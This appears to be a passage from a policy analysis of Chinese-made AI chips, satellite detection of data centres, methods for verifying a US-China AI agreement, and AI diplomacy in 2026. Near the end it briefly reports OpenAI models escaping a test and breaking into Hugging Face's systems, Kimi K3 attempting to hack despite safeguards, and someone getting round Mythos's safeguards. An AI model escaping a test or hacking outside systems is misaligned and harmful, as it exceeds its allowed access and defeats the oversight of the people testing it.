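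The campus has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling equipment. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as average servers in the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded that this zone probably holds ordinary computers and left it out of their estimate. Two buildings in the South zone and two in the West had dense rows of cooling units, enough to cool 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

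They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One photograph seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghost images, which appear when something moves while the satellite records one colour after another. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the first building's start in June 2025, the second's in May 2026 and the third's in August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in December, because a local government notice recorded its completion in September.

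The photographs do not show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after it is sold. They concluded that the first building got a mixture of 910Bs and 910Cs, and the later ones only 910Cs. They estimate that 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are in operation, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. Their 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

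Epoch AI lists the campus at 170 megawatts in use now and 216 once the fourth building starts, well short of 286. The difference comes from a report that data centres in the Horinger area fill only about 76 percent of their racks, and 76 percent of 286 is about 217. This one local statistic therefore lowers the estimate by about a quarter. The choice of chip matters more. If the three running buildings held B200s instead, at about 2 kilowatts each, the same 170 megawatts would power about 85,000 of them, equivalent to more than 210,000 H100s. Nothing suggests that Huawei fills its own campus with Nvidia chips, but the example shows that analysts who measure a site's power by satellite need other evidence to convert it into compute.

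The study takes its chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales, so it cannot independently check those estimates. Cottier and Bye say only that the result is plausible, since it would place about 11 percent of all 910Cs at Horinger. They know even less about who uses the campus. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, but the campus probably has many customers, and photographs cannot show what each one is training.

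The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. The study's range for Horinger is wide, but even at the top of it, the campus has far less computing power than Colossus 2. In a broad search of China's main data centre regions, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building for Ascend 950s should open.

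### How small a data centre outsiders can find

Horinger was easy to find because Huawei and the local government had announced it. Unannounced sites are harder to find, especially small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of other buildings.

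| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment seen from above | Data centres worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital's or hotel's | No estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10-megawatt limit is based on one experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four misses are weak evidence for a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten say an intelligence agency, or anyone who put in more effort, might find smaller sites.

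Without China's help, other methods would not let outsiders detect much more. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but they need access to Chinese airspace and can also photograph only the outside of a building. Electricity records would reveal a site with a large, constant load, but outsiders would need the utility to hand them over, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Workers may tell outsiders about a site, though a small site has fewer workers.

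These limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Even 10,000 H100s could train a model like Kimi K3 in about ten weeks.

Chinese chips are easier to find in one respect, because they need more electricity for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent (170 megawatts divided by 81,000), twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for the H100. A 10-megawatt site filled with 910Cs would hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents and would need five months for the same training run. So when Ascends replace Nvidia chips, satellites can detect smaller amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger in 2028 implies no improvement in efficiency, so this advantage should last for some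 years.

Substitution also weakens another check on hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if outsiders know how many chips the world has made and can trace most of them, the number left untraced limits the size of any hidden cluster. They put that number at around a million. When outsiders can only estimate how many chips China has made, the world total is less certain, and so is the limit.

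### What is lost when a Chinese chip replaces an imported one

| Kind of compute | Owner | Place | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold openly to China | Seller knows the first buyer; public knows a national total | Delivery address; large sites by satellite | Buyer's own declaration |
| Smuggled into China | Known in a few exposed cases | Rarely known | Rarely known |
| Rented abroad | Landlord, who also knows the customer | Known, and open to the host country | Amount and timing, from the landlord's records |
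| Made in China | Some large owners, from announcements and leaks | Large sites by satellite and from announcements | Company statements and leaks |

How much information outsiders lose depends on which kind of imported compute the Chinese chip replaces. If it replaces an Nvidia chip sold openly, they lose the seller's count of chips sold, its check on the customer, and the chance to verify the chip's location later. The count is the most valuable of these today. Nvidia has to publish its revenue, so anyone could see that it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in one quarter. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production vary widely. In April 2026 the House committee was still repeating an official estimate of at most 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis had put the number at 805,000. A fourfold disagreement about the largest Chinese producer would matter a great deal to anyone negotiating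 a limit on compute.

Outsiders lose much less knowledge of where the chips are, since the cooling units look the same whatever the brand of chip. They also lose almost no knowledge of how the chips are used, because a buyer in China never had to show anyone what it computed.

Outsiders may get a clearer view of China's computing power if Chinese chips replace smuggled ones. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute is more than five times the bottom, a slightly wider spread than that between the disputed estimates of Huawei's output. Huawei and local governments also publicize their large clusters, while buyers of smuggled chips have good reason not to.

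Outsiders would lose the most information if Chinese companies replaced chips rented abroad with chips at home. If the November 2026 rule on remote access led ByteDance to replace its 36,000 B200s in Malaysia with an equally powerful cluster of Ascend chips in China, analysts could probably find the new site and estimate its size to within a factor of two, as they did at Horinger. But no landlord outside China would know how much compute ByteDance was using or when, and no foreign court could order anyone to disclose it. The rule might instead reveal records of such use, because a landlord that applies for a licence will presumably have to tell BIS about its Chinese customers. Which effect is larger depends on how many licences BIS grants, and the rule had been in force for barely two weeks at the start of December.

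## Checking an AI agreement when one party makes its own chips

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training and admit each other's inspectors, those inspectors could count chips, read power meters, question staff and rerun some of the computations. Most of these methods would work about as well with Chinese chips as with American ones. A separate Chinese supply chain mainly makes it harder to know how many chips exist and to rely on the security features built into them.

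### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a system in which each government declares its large clusters and the work they do. Inspectors then check that the work happened as described, that it kept to the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no large clusters were left out.

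A government that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of false reports about declared clusters but only 20 percent of hidden clusters. The government would then hide a cluster, and the strong checks on declared clusters would hardly matter.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to find hidden clusters by tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many data centres, each small enough to be hard to find. Chips are also more closely tied to the activity an agreement would restrict than buildings are, and few factories make them. China's own chip production weakens only this last advantage.

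Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans, so the draft's limits are strict. Inspectors would monitor the production of processors and memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow each chip until it reached a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

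### Counting chips at the factory

Counting chips at the factory doesn't require a foreign supplier, but it does require access to Chinese factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three of TSMC's plants can run the process behind most of the world's AI chips. They consider monitoring feasible even with China's emerging supply chain, and the number of sites, at least, is probably small enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a study of 20 proposed methods, cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. China also has only a few main producers of AI processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

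It is harder to know what passes through those factories. The draft treaty treats EUV machines as a key input to watch, but SMIC makes AI chips without them. It uses older DUV machines, which are far more common, so inspectors would have more places to check for secret AI chip production.

Chinese designs can also lack features that inspectors would look for. Scher and colleagues say that today's AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and circuits for multiplying matrices. An inspector who tracked only HBM could miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory and is expected to account for half of the chips Huawei makes in 2026. The inspector could still identify the chip by its multiplication circuits, but only by examining the processor itself.

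A factory could also hide chips by underreporting its yield, the share of processor dies on a wafer that work. If 35 percent work but the factory reports 31.5 percent, a tenth of the working dies disappear from the records, even if inspectors counted every wafer correctly. To prevent this, inspectors would also have to test or destroy the rejects. The draft treaty has a similar rule for finished chips, which count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

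Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile plant for 13 years and weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left, without having to go inside. Chip inspectors could not work only from the gate, because a processor die is about the size of a postage stamp.

Beijing would have good reason to resist inspections, because details of a factory's yields and equipment would help American officials decide which tools to withhold next. Inspectors from a third party might be more acceptable, but Baker and colleagues note that a third-party body could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

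### Registers of owners and places

A register lists who owns each chip and where it is. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues think authorities could register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, but might not finish registering clusters as small as 16 until the second year.

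Chip owners can fill in a register without a common supplier or any access to factories, but inspectors need something to compare it with. They can use Nvidia's sales records for imported chips, while the records for Huawei chips would come from Huawei, a company under the control of the government they are checking. Counting chips at the factory would give inspectors an independent figure.

Chips made before the agreement were not counted this way. Scher and colleagues would still track them down, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. China's older Ascend chips may be easier to verify than its newer ones. Many of them contain TSMC dies and foreign memory, so inspectors could compare Huawei's declaration with the suppliers' records. No such records exist abroad for an Ascend 950 with an SMIC processor and Chinese memory.

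The largest uncertainty about the older stock of chips comes from smuggling, not Chinese manufacturing. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling is larger than Huawei's expected output for 2026. This uncertainty should shrink as the chips age, since most stay in use for only a few years.

### Devices inside the chips

A chip could also log its own work. A feature called secure boot restricts the chip to approved system software, which can keep the log and sign it with the chip's secret key. Baker and colleagues think this method could give the clearest view of what chips compute. It also depends more than the other methods on who made the chip.

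Ansari explains that a government with a good laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but cannot do this to many thousands of chips. It can, however, put the same hidden flaw in a whole production run by interfering with the design or the factory. China would struggle to do that to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. But it could order Huawei and SMIC to do it, and it could fear that Washington would give Nvidia a similar order.

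In principle, inspectors could check chips from a maker they do not trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the designer disclose the relevant parts of its design. Inspectors would then take random chips, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers. Inspectors would also have to search the disclosed design for back doors and make sure the designer no longer controlled the keys used to approve new software.

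Inspectors would also need to check the chip's speed. If Huawei declared a chip at 500 trillion operations a second and it could do 550 trillion, every declared data centre using it would have 10 percent more capacity than the inspectors knew about, even if every chip were accounted for. Comparing the chip with familiar ones might expose a large understatement, and scanning its circuits could expose a smaller one.

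Even on-chip controls from makers that both sides trusted might fail. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that held a high certification. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip production by then may be too dispersed for anyone to impose the controls. That is already partly true for China, because Washington can require them of Nvidia but only Beijing can require them of Huawei.

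### Devices beside the chips

Inspectors could instead attach their own equipment. A network tap records samples of the data passing between chips or servers, and a power meter shows how hard the chips are working. Inspectors would need access to data centres but not to chip factories, and the two sides would not need a common chip supplier. Both governments would have to examine the devices for hidden spying functions.

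Baker and colleagues favour this approach for existing hardware, because technicians can add some of the devices to chips already in use. The links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could store only a sample of the traffic. Tapping the faster links between individual chips would require changes to hardware that the chip's designer controls. Huawei connects its chips differently from Nvidia, so engineers would probably have to develop a separate tap for each.

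Power meters are simpler, but inspectors must know how much electricity each chip needs for a given job. An inspector who applied the H100's figure to the Ascends at Huawei's Horinger campus would overestimate the work done there by a factor of about two. Measurements on a few Ascend chips would correct most of that error. The method would still be imprecise, and Baker and colleagues recommend it mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

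### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors can check what a cluster computed by repeating parts of the computation. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors pick stretches between copies at random, repeat the training from the earlier copy, and see whether the result is close to the later one. If 5 percent of the stretches were forged and a rerun always exposed a forgery, 60 random checks would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. But a developer might forge a stretch well enough to pass, and researchers have not settled which further tests would prevent that.

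The reruns would take place on a small cluster secured by both governments, so inspectors could check the declaration without taking the model away. The two sides would not need a common chip supplier. But rerunning work done on Ascends is most faithful on the same chips, and a hidden flaw in them could falsify the test. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer convert its code to run on hardware the inspectors trust. Simulating the chip in software is another option, but it could take about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would suit only very small samples.

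### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Physical inspection works on chips from any maker. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show whether any leave. Ansari rates this method as ready for use today, unlike most of the technical methods negotiators would want for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. Yet no member has ever used that right, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, so even a strong formal right to inspect may have little effect between rivals.

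Interviews and whistleblowers do not depend on the supply chain either. Developing a leading model has usually involved hundreds of people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for an early Gemini model. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on an American financial regulator's programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

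A Chinese supply chain gives inspectors more people to question. Someone who secretly diverted chips would need help at the factory. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally takes several layers of approval. A determined state could still confine the secret to a small, closely watched group, and that group can shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

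| Method | Common foreign supplier needed? | Access to Chinese chip factories needed? | Effect of a second supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory count | No | Yes | More factories, unfamiliar designs, unknown yields |
| Register | No, though its records help | Only to check the register | Sales records come from the party under inspection |
| Devices inside chips | In practice, yes for now | Yes, to trust Chinese chips | No maker that both sides trust |
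| Devices beside chips | No | No | More designs to fit and measure |
| Rerunning work | No | No | Extra conversion and testing |
| Data centre inspections | No | No | Little |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | No | No | More people who might talk |

### What a 10 percent counting error allows

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If inspectors could count them only to within 10 percent, they could not rule out that 88,000 were missing. The draft treaty rates an H100-equivalent at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose the missing chips ran for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 35 percent of their peak speed:

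88,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about 12 times the estimate for training Kimi K3. The draft treaty would require approval for any training run above 10²² operations and ban runs above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to pause AI training worldwide, mentions 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling.

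| Limit (operations) | Source | How many times over the limit after 100 days | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²², approval required | Scher and colleagues | 26,000 | 5 minutes |
| 10²³, ban on further training | Scher and colleagues | 2,600 | 55 minutes |
| 10²⁴, ban on new training | Scher and colleagues | 260 | 9 hours |
| 10²⁵, example ceiling | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 26 | 4 days |

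About 330 hidden H100-equivalents could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 100 days. Inspectors would have to account for Huawei's output to within one part in 2,600 to rule this out. A factory count is unlikely to be that exact, so an agreement with a limit this low would have to combine several verification methods.

The calculation somewhat exaggerates what a cheat could do. Many of the missing chips might be 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training, and Huawei has reported reaching 30 percent of peak speed in training, not the 35 percent assumed. At Horinger's efficiency, 88,000 H100-equivalents would also draw about 185 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect if the chips were all at one site. The cheat could divide them among 19 sites of less than 10 megawatts each, but would then have to train one model across all 19. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion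 parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Kimi K3 is far larger, though sites within one country could have much faster links.

Counting errors can also accumulate. If inspectors missed a tenth of Huawei's output every year, the hidden stock would grow until the oldest chips wore out. China would face a larger version of this problem, since a 10 percent error in counting Nvidia's 2026 output would leave 2.3 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, 26 times as many as in the Huawei example. Some of those chips would be in other countries, but that would do little to reassure Beijing.

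How much error an agreement can tolerate depends on what it limits. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be practical to monitor only activities that use hundreds of thousands of chips. Under a limit of that size, 88,000 missing chips would be concerning but would not by themselves be a violation. A discrepancy could also be an honest mistake. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for an explanation first, then investigate, and only later demand a pause or penalties.

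### Whether two supply chains could help

China may never trust American chips, as its suspicion of the H20 suggests, which complicates the assumption so far that inspection works best when both sides trust the same chips. Several proposals would give China more reason for distrust by making chips slow down or stop unless a licence is renewed. Ansari expects many countries to reject this, because it would let a few chip-producing states switch off other countries' computers. If China depended on Nvidia, it might see inspection as one more form of American control, whereas with its own chips it could admit inspectors without also letting Washington switch off its computers.

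A second chip industry could also improve the inspectors' equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same check on devices from different suppliers. If one supplier had rigged its device, the results would disagree, unless the other had cheated in the same way. American and Chinese companies seem unlikely to conspire against both governments. A joint inspection cluster with hardware from both countries could therefore be more credible than one built entirely by either.

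This is a good argument for China having some ability to make chips, but a weaker one for making them at scale. An inspection cluster needs few AI chips, and older Chinese factories could make simple sensors and meters. China already has the industry for that. Every further chip it makes adds to what inspectors must count but does little to make their equipment more trustworthy. The political benefit is harder to judge, because having its own chips might make Beijing more comfortable with inspections but would also give it less need to accept them.

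### Better algorithms and the limits of counting

Every method based on counting compute weakens as algorithms improve, whoever makes the chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. In the example above, 330 hidden H100-equivalents could reach the treaty's threshold for banning new training in 100 days. After three years at that rate, 12 could train an equally capable model in the same time. To offer the same protection, the 16-chip limit for unregistered clusters would have to fall below one H100.

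Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the ceiling whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute. That keeps the rule up to date, but a lower ceiling requires a more accurate count. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs, though the research restrictions would be even harder to verify. They cite an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. No factory count would reveal a project that small, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

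Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. On that view, inspectors would need a reliable count of Chinese and American chips until those defences were ready, but would not need to find every small cluster forever.

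## Controls as leverage and as obstacle in AI diplomacy

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI, so neither the United States nor China inspects the other's AI chips. China's domestically made chips therefore escape very little oversight today. The controls matter more for their effect on an agreement that the two governments might still reach. Defenders of the controls hope that chip scarcity will provide leverage to secure one, while critics fear that withholding chips makes one less likely.

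### What oversight exists in late 2026

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue. However, officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Days after the New York talks, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold further talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both governments, in which they promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

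Bessent later said that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but he did not explain how either side would check the other's compliance (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

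Broader bodies have even less power over developers. Governments have held AI summits since 2023, and the United States, Britain and several allies have linked their AI safety institutes in a network. China presented its own counterpart to these institutes at the Paris summit in February 2025. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI that August. These bodies study risks and share methods, but none can order a company to stop training a model. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Seventeen Chinese companies signed similar voluntary commitments that December.

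Domestic rules have more force. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, though its standards deal more with forbidden content than with loss of control. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a June 2026 executive order in the United States created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Neither country's rules give foreigners a right to inspect its laboratories.

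Foreign governments can still test Chinese models that anyone can use. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. The testers did not need Beijing's consent or a count of Chinese chips. They could test a model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips in the same way if its developer released it.

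The American government is one reason nothing stronger exists. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice).

### Chips in return for inspection

The leverage argument has three premises: that China wants foreign AI chips badly enough to accept inspection in exchange for them, that the United States is willing to make that trade, and that withholding chips in the meantime makes China willing to concede more.

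Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is the most detailed version. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier training and check that countries met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without safeguards. A country that later complied could then buy them. The condition would apply to all of a country's frontier training, so it could cover models trained on domestically made chips, which the conditions on H200 sales cannot.

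Belfield proposes building the agreement in four steps. First, chipmakers and large buyers would give each chip an identity number and report transfers to a registry. Sellers would then document who held the chips at each stage and accept random audits. Third, chips made later would carry security features such as location checks. Finally, members would make exports depend on the agency's findings. The registry could conveniently start with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta), but none of them could report what Huawei makes with SMIC.

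The proposal relies on chips going out of date, so that no country can escape the agreement by stockpiling them, and on China being unable to make its own. In 2024, Belfield judged Chinese self-sufficiency to be "years if not decades away". Huawei's small output in 2026 suggests that his judgment was reasonable, at least about the quantity of chips.

Belfield nevertheless does not expect China to join. He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely, because of hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and the allies' fear of Chinese spying. So even the best-developed plan for using chips as leverage would mainly constrain countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and China's independent track would remain outside the agency.

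Some Chinese scholars also reject the model behind the proposal. Su and Jia (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in the journal *国际政治研究* that comparing AI with nuclear technology hides differences in how the two work and cause harm. They add that the comparison casts China and the United States as Cold War rivals and overlooks everyone else. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". An agreement that denied chips in the name of safety would face the same objection.

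### Whether either government wants the trade

Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington in September, but Bessent told CNBC in November that China had placed few H200 orders because it was trying to build its own chips. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 looks like a serious problem for the leverage argument. But Beijing could hold both positions if it wants Nvidia's newest chips, or the machines to make its own, and sees little value in an older chip that comes with a tariff and disclosure rules. In that case, China still wants something from Washington, but it is the technology Washington is least willing to sell.

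The American side of the bargain is missing too. The new licence rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open afterwards. In AsiaOne, Bessent says that the H200 is the firm upper limit on chip sales and that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He mentions no inspection that would change this.

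The United States has allowed some chip sales to China in exchange for money and minerals. It took a share of the revenue from the H20 and a tariff on the H200, and in July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the H20's return to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Chips evidently have some bargaining value, but offering them in exchange for inspection remains untested, so the lack of an inspection agreement is little evidence of whether such an offer could produce one.

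Scarcity may raise the bargaining value of US chips for a while, but Chinese production lowers it. An H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so a deal for a million H200s would have added slightly more than Huawei's entire expected output in 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, and the same deal would add only 6 to 8 percent. The United States could offer newer chips instead, but it would have to keep improving the offer to preserve its value. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by citing smuggling and better algorithms, which also let Chinese developers do without a deal.

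India opened some of its home-built reactors to inspectors because it needed uranium, so a bargain of this kind is possible in principle. China would find the concession harder. Another Chatham House analysis argues that Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods, and that Washington has no reason to bind its own companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The first objection is weaker against agreements limited to counting chips, because inspectors can do that without seeing a model. But they would have to enter Chinese chip factories, and Beijing would want to hide those factories' yields and equipment for as long as the controls on chipmaking tools last. The controls therefore give Washington something to offer in exchange for inspections, but they also give China more reason to refuse them.

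### Whether the controls obstruct cooperation

Critics see the controls mainly as an obstacle. They argue that Beijing reads the controls as an attempt to contain China, that the resulting distrust reduces exchange on safety, and that each side then hurries because it cannot be sure what the other is doing. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025), the strongest statement of this case, argues that American policy has blocked progress on an international safety regime and will continue to do so, since no safeguards can work worldwide without China. It also warns that if each side believes the other is close to AI that would give it a decisive advantage, one of them might attack data centres or Beijing might move against Taiwan.

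That account overstates how much the controls have hindered the talks themselves. The Geneva meeting and the 2026 dialogue both came after the October 2022 controls, as did a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington even tightened its rules during the week of the Shenzhen meeting without stopping it. The Cairo Review's author attended the closed-door session in Paris where China presented its new safety institute, more than two years into the controls. Unofficial contact has also continued. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held talks on AI and security in Munich in February 2026 with Brookings, an American think tank, and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, according to the Tsinghua center's 2026 report on the misuse of AI by non-state groups.

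A milder claim, that the controls kept these exchanges shallow, is more plausible. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to protest against American restrictions. But the two governments had no comparable dialogue on AI before 2022 against which to judge the depth of these talks.

The evidence on racing is similarly indirect. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, shows how American politicians and companies invoke the Chinese threat when they argue against safety rules. OpenAI, for instance, warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri finds the same logic in China. But fear of losing the race also produced the export controls. If Washington lifted them, the fear would remain and might grow, because Chinese developers would have more chips.

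### What Chinese officials and researchers say

Official Chinese writing on AI now includes the risk of losing control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later.

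The essay also explicitly supports the obstacle argument. Qing Yuan blames repeated unilateral export controls by "individual countries", along with exclusive clubs outside the UN, for the decline in trust between major powers. He says cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment can hardly advance as a result. This is good evidence of how the party wants others to see the controls, but weaker evidence of what the controls did, since the party has an obvious interest in having them lifted. Qing Yuan also first lists three other obstacles that would exist without any export controls: negotiations slower than the technology, too many uncoordinated forums, and agreed principles that nobody turns into compatible rules.

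Other Chinese statements show a willingness to discuss caution, but they usually portray the United States as careless. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website blamed the American preference for markets over safety. It called on leading companies everywhere to add safeguards, and it opposed stretching national security to cover AI. In January the AI researcher Zeng Yi told 人民日报 (2026), the party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down slightly and build a solid foundation for safety than to rush. He wanted an international body with the power to act.

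If Beijing's calls for human control of AI are sincere, the export controls have not stopped it from taking the danger seriously, and a future negotiation would start from some shared concern. Its actions are less encouraging. In July 2026 it founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. None of the 29 member countries is a major Western democracy, and Roytburg reports that Beijing promotes it to poorer countries as a way to share AI. Beijing has not publicly offered to let foreigners count its chips or to cap its own training runs, and a government can easily call for human control until someone asks for verification.

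### Whether a lead gives room to slow down

Defenders of the controls have a good reply to the charge of racing. They argue that a country needs a large lead to pause, test its models and fix what it finds without being overtaken. On this view, the controls make it easier for the United States to be cautious.

The size of the American lead limits how much developers can slow down out of caution before China catches up. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China since 2022. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, China would need about nine and a half months to close a sevenfold gap after a complete American halt (ln 7.2 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.79 years). If American developers halved their pace instead, the gap would last about 19 months. This rough calculation assumes equal methods, and the gaps between released models are mostly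 shorter. Still, even several months would allow a good deal of testing.

So far the United States has used its lead mainly to delay the release of models. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to trusted defenders. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because someone had found a way round their safeguards. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The order did not require Anthropic to slow its training.

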